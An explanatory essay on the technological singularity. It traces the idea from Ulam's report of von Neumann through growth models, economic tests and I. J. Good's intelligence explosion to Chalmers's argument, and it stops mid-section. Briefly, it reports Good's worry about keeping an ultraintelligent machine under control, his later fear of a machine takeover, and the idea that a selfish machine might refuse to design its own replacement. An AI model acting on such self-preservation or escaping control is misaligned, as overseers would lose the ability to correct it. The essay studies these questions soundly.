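# The technological singularity as its proponents define it

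## What the singularity claims and the terms needed to follow it

The technological singularity is a supposed transition after which machines drive technical progress, which no longer depends on people or is limited by their pace. Until now, people have used tools to change the world. A plough, a steam engine or a computer multiplies what a person can do, but people decided to build it, worked out how, and later designed the better model that replaced it. Proponents hold that at the singularity, machines would take over this work, both changing the world and designing better machines.

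The singularity claim combines two ideas, that machines will take over invention and that invention will speed up. Either could be true without the other. Machines might take over and invent at a steady pace, or people might keep inventing, faster every decade, with machines as tools. Most writers assume that the two happen together, as in the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine more intelligent than any person would design still better machines. Judging whether they do requires terms for describing growth and terms for describing what people still do.

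### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The first recorded use of the word "singularity" for a turning point in technical history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the modern computer, had died in February 1957. In the article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

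That sentence is the only record of the remark, and it is Ulam's paraphrase. He does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". The sentence follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science, and the next paragraph is about his sense of humour. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already in the draft Ulam sent to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957. Ulam described the draft as "written in haste", and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

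Ulam's report describes an acceleration and an end to human affairs in their present form, but it mentions no machine intelligence or any other mechanism. He spends pages of the article on von Neumann's work on computers, and he ranks the theory of automata, a mathematical treatment of both machines and nervous systems, among his friend's most fertile ideas, but he connects neither with the singularity. He names nuclear energy as the technology that von Neumann expected to change society most. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), who popularized the term, noticed the omission and wrote that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress".

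*Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay in *Fortune* magazine, supports that reading. Von Neumann argued that cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication had been speeding up large undertakings since the eighteenth century. Because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, people had mostly used the extra speed to run bigger operations over more of the earth, rather than to finish sooner. But the earth is finite, and by the 1950s the room for expansion was running out. Nuclear weapons had made even large countries too small to defend, and he expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades. Further acceleration would therefore strain political institutions that could no longer expand. He wrote that nobody could say how the crisis would end.

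In the essay, people make every invention and have to cope with the results. Its remedy is day-to-day human judgement, and it ends with a call for patience, flexibility and intelligence. If the conversation Ulam remembered ran along the same lines, the first "singularity" was a political and geographical crisis caused by human inventors. This can only be an inference from a related text, because the conversation is undated.

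Ulam also assessed von Neumann as a forecaster. He wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical procedure for extending a function beyond the region where its values are already known. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

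### An infinite value and a horizon

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. For example, as *x* shrinks from 1 to a tenth to a hundredth, 1 divided by *x* grows from 1 to 10 to 100, and at zero it has no value. When a quantity grows without limit as time approaches a fixed date, mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the standard explanation of the name, which is that a function breaks down, usually because it has grown towards infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress.

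A bouncing ball shows what such a singularity means in practice. Suppose the ball keeps a quarter of its energy at each bounce, so that each flight lasts half as long as the one before. If the first takes one second, the next takes half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth. The equations predict infinitely many bounces, but the flights add up to only two seconds, so the frequency of bouncing has a finite-time singularity at the two-second mark. A real ball is lying on the floor by then. The equations were good until very near the end, and the infinity marks the point where they stopped describing the ball.

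The same caution applies to any curve of technical progress that reaches infinity on a given date. No physical quantity becomes infinite. If the curve has fitted well so far, we can infer that something in the process must have changed by that date, but not whether the change will be a transformation or a stop, like a ball coming to rest.

Ulam's word "essential" complicates this a little, because in complex analysis an essential singularity is different from a point where a function goes to infinity, which is called a pole. Near an essential singularity, the function has no limit, finite or infinite, and it comes arbitrarily close to every complex value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. Both men knew the term well. If they meant it strictly, the image suggests lost regularity more than runaway speed. But they may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense, since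 the whole remark is an analogy and Ulam hedges it with "the appearance".

Physicists also use the word singularity, for the state inside a black hole where general relativity predicts that the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. As in the mathematical sense, the equations stop giving finite answers. Popular writing more often borrows the image of the event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light or other signal can escape. Nothing has to become infinite there, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross the horizon without noticing anything odd, but people who stay outside cannot observe what happens inside. Vinge, who wrote of the end of the human era, used a similar image when he described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future".

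The two images lead to different claims. An infinite value concerns a measurable quantity, so a proponent can plot it, fit a curve and name a date, and a critic can wait to check the prediction. A horizon concerns what a particular observer can foresee, so it moves with the observer. It requires neither a curve nor acceleration, because a slow change can be as hard to predict as a fast one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records the view that some version of the singularity has already happened, because earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted the present, with its internet and mobile phones. This is a problem for the horizon image, because if being unforeseeable is enough, history may hold several singularities, and a future one would need some further feature to set it apart.

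Ulam's sentence fits neither image neatly. It describes acceleration, as the first image does, but Ulam then writes that human affairs could not *continue*. This is different from saying that nobody could foresee what follows, because a person can predict with complete confidence that something will end.

### Three kinds of growth

Only one of the three common patterns of growth reaches infinity on a specific date. The differences between them therefore matter for the singularity, although people often call any rapid growth "exponential".

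Three imaginary bank accounts make the differences concrete. Each adds interest continuously, and each doubles the deposit in the first ten years.

The first account pays a fixed 6.9 per cent a year, so its balance grows exponentially, which means at a constant percentage rate. If *x* is the balance and *r* the rate, then d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, and the doubling time is always ln 2 / *r*.

The second starts at 4.8 per cent interest, and the bank doubles the rate every ten years, whatever the balance. This is double-exponential growth, which has the form *x* = *a*^(*b*^*t*), where *a* and *b* are constants greater than 1. It eventually outgrows any exponential, but the balance is still finite on every date.

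The third deposit starts at 5 per cent, and its rate rises in proportion to the balance, reaching 10 per cent once the deposit has doubled and 20 per cent once it has doubled again. This is hyperbolic growth, described by the equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², where *k* is a constant. The solution, *x* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*)), has no value at the date *T*. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before *T*.

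| Years taken by each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Years to complete 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Double-exponential | 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | about 100 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | just under 20 |

In the hyperbolic account, the doubling times get shorter, like the ball's flights between bounces, and also add up to a finite total. The balance would become infinite in the twentieth year, which is called a finite-time singularity, but the bank will have failed before then.

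An exponential curve has no such point. A depositor in the first account sees the same percentage growth in year 50 as in year 5. Steady exponential growth, however fast, therefore gives no date for a singularity in the mathematical sense. Anyone who starts from an exponential trend has to define the singularity some other way, for instance as the moment the rising quantity crosses a threshold. Von Neumann described a trend of this sort in a talk on atomic defence. He estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, and he called the implied thousandfold increase in ten years astounding (ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024). He drew no conclusion in that talk about machines that think.

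The patterns are harder to tell apart in real data than on paper. Patchy historical records may not distinguish a second doubling that takes 5.8 years from one that takes 5, even though only one of the two curves has a final date. Real growth may also follow a fourth pattern, the S-shaped or logistic curve, which starts off much like an exponential and gives little early sign that it will flatten as it nears a limit.

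### Three senses of independence

A growth curve doesn't show what people are doing while the quantity grows. "Independent of people" can mean at least three things, and a writer can claim one without claiming the others.

**Independence in execution** means that machines do the work. A washing machine, for example, runs unattended once someone has chosen the load and the programme. Von Neumann's essay describes a good deal of this kind of independence. He traced automatic control back to the governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine, and described machines of his own day with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, performing millions of "regulated, preplanned actions per second". The actions were "preplanned" because people had decided beforehand what the machines would do.

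**Independence in direction** means that machines choose what work to do. For example, a music service left running after an album ends will keep picking songs. The listener didn't ask for these songs, but can still skip them or turn the service off.

Direction affects speed as well as authority. Von Neumann's point about human reaction times was that a process involving people runs at a human pace at some stage. Suppose a project takes ten days, with machines working for nine and a person spending one day deciding what to try next. If the machines become a thousand times faster, their nine days shrink to 13 minutes, but the project still takes a day and 13 minutes. That is less than a tenfold speedup, and however fast the machines get, the project can't reach tenfold unless the person decides more quickly or the machines take over the deciding. It is therefore hard to argue from faster execution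 alone that human speed will stop limiting progress.

**Independence in control** means that people can no longer stop or correct what is happening. A car rolling downhill with failed brakes is independent in this sense, even though it makes no choices. People can therefore lose control without having handed direction to a machine, and they can also hand over direction while keeping control, as with the music service.

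Losing control in this sense differs from being unwilling to use it. Von Neumann thought it futile to ban dangerous technologies one at a time. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate, that a ban would have to be enforced worldwide, and that "the counsel of restraint is unlikely to be heeded". The obstacles he described were human disagreement and appetite for progress, so the laboratories of 1955 would have stopped if everyone had agreed to stop. If a process were beyond human control, even a unanimous decision to halt it would come too late or have no effect.

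## Von Foerster's 1960 equation and the search for acceleration in population and output

In November 1960, two years after Ulam reported his conversation with von Neumann, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. In it, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois used a formula for world population to calculate the date of a singularity. If population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on the date in the title.

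Economists later searched population figures, estimates of world output and national accounts for the same signs that growth itself speeds up over the long run. Most of this work concerns people, farms and factories, but machine intelligence appears late in it as one possible cause of the next acceleration.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate. A larger human population can organise itself better against natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

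A population grows as d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the number of people and *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. In the paper, *a* instead rises with the population, as *a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *a*₀ and *k* are constants. The solution is *N* = *K* / (*T* − *t*)^*k*, which has no value at the date *T*. If *k* equals 1, this is the hyperbolic growth of the third bank account.

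To find the constants, the authors collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The fitted value of *k* was almost exactly 1. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, which is too wide to support an exact day.

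Von Foerster and his coauthors also calculated how close earlier rulers would have come to the same date using the equation and the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They replied that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back.

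Despite its jokes, the paper addressed a real dispute about population control. Optimists thought that technology would feed any number of people, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his co-authors sided with the optimists on food, because population had followed the curve through several technological revolutions, but they said our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding the population steady by keeping the average family to just over two children. In this account, people drive the acceleration and can end it by limiting the size of their families.

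### How the curve failed

The formula's values for three later dates, set beside United Nations estimates, show when it went wrong.

| World population (billions) | 1960 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2.8 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| United Nations estimate | 3.0 | 6.1 | 7.8 |

In 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, the real population was still ahead of the formula, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*. The formula, however, needs the growth rate to keep climbing, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Because the peak rate was higher than the formula required at the time, the population built up a lead that lasted until the mid-1990s. Judged by the totals alone, the equation therefore seemed to work for 25 years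 after its main assumption, a rising growth rate, had failed.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Average births per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two today, close to the family size the paper prescribed. China enforced limits, but in most countries couples chose smaller families as incomes, schooling and access to contraception improved. Food production kept up with population, as the optimists had said it would.

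*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026), a paper on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, noted in October 2026 that the world population was still finite. Von Foerster's equation predicted an infinite population the following month and already gave a figure of more than a trillion people. The actual population was a little over 8 billion.

### Kremer's explanation

The curve's eventual failure doesn't explain why it had fitted for so long. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation based on two assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). The first is that more people have more ideas, since each person has some small chance of inventing something that everyone can then use. The second is that better ideas feed more people. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that populations grow until most of their members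 live near subsistence. If so, a better plough or crop in earlier times increased the population and left the average diet about the same.

Together the two assumptions make a feedback loop. Suppose a population of 10 million improves its farming enough to feed 1 per cent more people each century. Once it reaches 100 million, it has ten times as many inventors, so it can feed 10 per cent more people each century.

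In Kremer's simplest version, output is *Y* = *Ap*^α, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The constant α is below 1 because land is limited, so each extra farmer adds less output than the one before. Technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is a constant. If income per person (*Y*/*p*) stays the same, population must grow at the rate *gp*/(1 − α), which is proportional to population itself. Population then follows von Foerster's curve with *k* equal to 1.

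Kremer's data go back much further than von Foerster's. According to Ord's summary in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the growth rates of population and the economy rose substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the population at the time. However, ancient population figures are rough guesses, so a close fit to them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Kremer found a second kind of evidence in regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions could hold more people, so on his theory they should have advanced faster. By about 1500 their technology did rank by size, with the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. These are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals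 people could domesticate.

The same account explains why the acceleration ended. Kremer allowed for people to have fewer children once incomes rise far enough. Better technology then makes people richer without making them more numerous, so the second half of the loop fails. Researchers could measure the acceleration in world population over many centuries without referring to machine intelligence, and it stopped while technology was still improving.

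Kremer's first assumption may also be too optimistic. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out. His equation, as Ord sets it out, is d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β). Here *L* is the number of people, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *L* stops growing, technology improves more slowly than exponentially. On this view, even steady progress requires a growing population, and acceleration would need another supply of researchers. In later models of an intelligence explosion, AI systems provide that supply by taking the place of people.

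### Hanson's growth eras

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, instead describes two million years of estimated world output as a few separate eras. Growth within each era was exponential, and the doubling time fell sharply from one era to the next.

While people lived by hunting and gathering, output doubled about every 224,000 years. With farming, the doubling time fell to about 900 years, and with industry to about 6 years. World output grew a few hundredfold in each era before the next began, and it grew at least a hundred times as fast in each new era as in the one before. Hanson tentatively inferred that another era might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

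Farming sped growth up by a factor of about 250 and industry by about 140. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of roughly nine to sixteen days. The result depends heavily on the 6-year figure, which is an estimate of the industrial era's full speed. At recent growth rates of about 3 per cent a year, world output takes more than 20 years to double. Using 20 years instead, and recalculating the industrial factor to match, gives a doubling time of one to five months.

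In patchy ancient data, a series of ever faster exponentials looks much like a hyperbola. But a hyperbola accelerates continuously, whereas growth within each of Hanson's eras can continue at a steady rate for a long time, so a century without acceleration wouldn't be evidence against his model. His forecast of a fourth era rests on only two earlier transitions, and the growth record can't show what would cause the next one. Hanson suggests machine intelligence, based on a separate argument about what machines could do.

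### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Von Foerster and Hanson extrapolated from past growth. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, instead asked what an economy would look like shortly before a singularity caused by information technology, and whether the US economy looked like that. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; published version, Nordhaus 2021) sets the threshold at economic growth of 20 per cent a year.

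He started from the premise that faster computers do not by themselves make an economy grow faster. People need more than software, and almost everything they buy also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily computers and other information capital can replace those other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that a hospital divides its budget equally between staff and computing, and the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is above 1, the hospital shifts so much work to computers that computing takes up more than half of its budget, and further progress in computing matters more. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks, and staff costs limit what the hospital can do.

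In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. For decades little seems to change, though capital's share of national income rises slowly. The growth rate passes 20 per cent a year at about the time that share passes 80 per cent, and after about 70 years it is too high to fit on the chart. Wages are rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80, but workers receive a vanishing share of national income. Machines do nearly all the work by then, though people may still own them and collect the income. In the terms set out earlier, the machines have independence in execution, but the model includes no assumptions about direction or control.

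Nordhaus's model has no finite-time singularity, although he called its growth unbounded. Once capital does nearly all the work, output is roughly *Y* = *cAK*, where *K* is the amount of capital, *A* is its productivity and *c* is a constant. If people reinvest a fraction *s* of output, capital grows at the rate *scA*. Because *A* rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, which makes output double-exponential. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does reach infinity in finite time. Nordhaus assumed that capital improves at a steady rate, whereas in the newer model the economy produces the data that make capital more productive, though with diminishing returns to extra data. The newer model also treats substitution differently. At any given moment, how easily capital replaces labour depends on how much tasks rely on one another. But machines can completely replace workers within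 a task, and as data make capital more productive, this eventually outweighs that dependence.

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers might drive an acceleration by spending more and more on the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production.

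| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | About 1, so ambiguous | None given |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | None given |
| Capital's share of income | Rising, with 80% as the threshold | Positive: up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
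| Capital compared with output | Rising faster and faster | Negative: falling slowly since 1960 | None given |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive, but slow | More than 100 years |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Productivity speeding up in industries that use information technology | Negative: no broad speed-up to 2014 | None given |

The sixth test addresses a common Silicon Valley complaint, made by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of the value of apps and digital devices. Nordhaus agreed that the figures understate growth in some sectors, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should have had unexplained gains in productivity, and they had not.

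Four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous. The other two were weakly positive, with thresholds about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

The two projected dates are the weakest part of this analysis. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in capital's share in a straight line, but in his own theory the economy changes slowly at first and then very fast. If the theory is right, a straight line through the slow phase will put the threshold too late. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether acceleration had begun by 2015 than of when it might begin.

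They also cover only one route to accelerating growth. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Most proponents of a singularity expect machines to speed up invention, but in this model they only replace workers. Nordhaus discussed models in which the results of research speed up further research. He set them aside because productivity growth hadn't accelerated and because they assume that research doesn't run into diminishing returns. The productivity evidence comes from a period when people, not machines, did the research.

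Forecasters who start from what AI may become able to do reach much earlier dates. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* cites a draft estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI about a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. She defined it as AI that pushes world growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year, a threshold close to Nordhaus's. Economic data can't show which dates are right until such AI systems exist and firms use them.

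### Gordon's slowdown

Nordhaus's second test relied partly on figures compiled by Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that growth has been slowing. The key measure is total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. Economists treat it as a rough gauge of innovation. In Gordon's figures it grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Its growth rose to about 1 per cent a year in the internet boom of 1994 to 2004, then fell to 0.4 per cent in the following decade.

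Gordon's explanation is that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century could happen only once. Electric light, running water, the telephone and the car transformed nearly every part of daily life, while computers and the internet chiefly changed entertainment, communication and office work. He also expected an ageing population, a levelling-off in education, rising inequality and government debt to hold back incomes.

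Rapid progress in computing does not imply a general acceleration in the economy. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but for most of the second half of that period, productivity in the economy as a whole grew more slowly than before.

Gordon's figures can't show that the slowdown will last, though, because his judgement that no comparable wave of inventions is coming is a forecast. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took the opposite view of digital technology in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Brynjolfsson later argued that the gains arrive late because firms first spend years reorganising their work around a new technology. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, a pattern he calls a J-curve.

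### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Some readers of the latest American data think productivity growth has begun to pick up. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February a claim that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms moved into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve.

An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated before the official figures came out that productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, just below the long-run average of 2 per cent. The article also cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for about 90 per cent of growth in the first half of that year. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

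The source of a productivity gain matters as well as its size. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared recent gains with earlier ones. Between 1995 and 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. After the financial crisis, productivity rose because employers cut working hours faster than output fell. CSIS judged that the gains of 2022 to 2025 resemble those after the crisis.

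Investors are betting on larger gains. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five biggest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend about double that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This figure reflects the firms' expectations, which could be wrong.

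The broadest check is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's approach every month. The lab kept three of his six tests, on productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped two because they are hard to measure, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower it. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but the lab argues that it would fall because each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more. If so, Nordhaus's unfavourable result on this test, one of four, may not count against a singularity.

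The tracker also measures interest rates, energy use and other quantities, for a total of 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six of them neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity. It rated four as mild evidence of a transformation, including interest rates and electricity generation. The two it rated as strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

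Those two strong ratings depend on how the lab sets its baseline. The lab compares recent values with what would be normal if each trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that has kept rising at its old pace can be rated as strong evidence. The lab describes both shares as continuing their historical upward trends, and it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" in the data as a whole.

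## Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965

Kremer, Hanson and Nordhaus looked for acceleration in historical records. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, instead imagined a single machine and worked out what it would be able to build. His argument takes up only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning.

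### From one machine to an explosion

Good's reasoning can be set out in five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
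5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's argument depends on counting the design of machines as an intellectual activity. A machine that is better than every engineer at designing machines can work on its own successor. Beating every grandmaster at chess would not give a machine this ability, because designing a chess machine takes different skills from playing chess.

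The first ultraintelligent machine could design a machine more intelligent than itself. If people built it, it is roughly the best that human designers can do. Because it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work.

Good's argument has two gaps. First, he compared the machine with any one person, but thousands of specialists work together to design a modern computer. A machine could outclass each of them and still achieve less than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine would narrow this difference, if people had enough hardware. Second, Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not explain why the improvements would stay large. The second machine might be much better than the first, and the third hardly better than the second.

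Good argued that the ultraintelligent machine would cause acceleration. In an earlier essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before. He did not predict the machine from a speed-up already under way, so the failure of von Foerster's curve does not count against him. His argument is consistent with productivity stagnating for a century before someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine, or accelerating for a century without anyone building one.

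### What the machine was for

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He had described the machine's uses in more detail in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he expected such machines to take on the hardest problems in science and to bring "giant strides every month" in medicine. They would also give political and economic advice, which people would need partly because of problems the machines would cause. Good expected the elimination of disease to cause overpopulation, and efficient robots to cause unemployment.

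Good wanted there to be only one ultraintelligent machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

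Many quotations of the 1965 paper's sentence about the last invention leave out its final condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the sentence in full. Good was asking for more than obedience, because people would not know how to control something so much more intelligent than themselves, and the machine would have to explain it to them. The condition is therefore hard to check, since anyone who needs the machine's help to control it will also struggle to tell whether its advice is honest.

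Good later became more pessimistic. In an autobiographical note from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

### The forecast

In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. Three years later, in a passage that Vinge quotes, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

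Good thought computer components would probably work about a million times as fast as the brain's, and by 2000 they did. Desktop processors ran at a billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second. But nobody knew how to turn that speed into general intelligence. In the 1962 essay, Good had suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that.

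Good had also described what would happen if machine intelligence had a ceiling, which he thought unlikely. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

Good was wrong about when the machine would be built, but his argument about what would happen afterwards does not depend on the date.

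### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
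- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

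Chalmers allowed far more time than Good, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He judged intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his conclusion does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

Chalmers gave two main arguments that AI is possible. First, the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same much faster. Both arguments concern what is possible in the long run and do not identify a method. Chalmers acknowledged that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

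The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. If the only route to AI were a non-extendible method, progress could stop at the human level.

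The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. It relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Even if all the necessary abilities exist, people or machines might not use them. Chalmers divided the possible reasons, which he called defeaters, into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines don't want to continue, or when someone actively stops them.

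He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, but he wasn't sure governments would try to prevent an explosion. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try, because a foreign power might then cause one first.

Machines might also refuse to take part. Good had written in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and his solution was to let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers noted that a single AI+ that strongly valued creating better successors might be enough to continue the process, but only if it came first, because otherwise other AI+ systems might be able to block it.

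### How the chain runs away or fizzles

Chalmers's proportionality thesis can be written as a formula. Let *G* be a system's intelligence and *G*′ the highest intelligence that the system is able to create. The thesis requires that, for any system *a* more intelligent than system *b*:

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

Suppose that people create a machine δ times as intelligent as they are, where δ is greater than 1. By the thesis, that machine can create one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence can reach at least δ^*n* times the human level. If δ is 1.1, each generation gains at least 10 per cent over the last.

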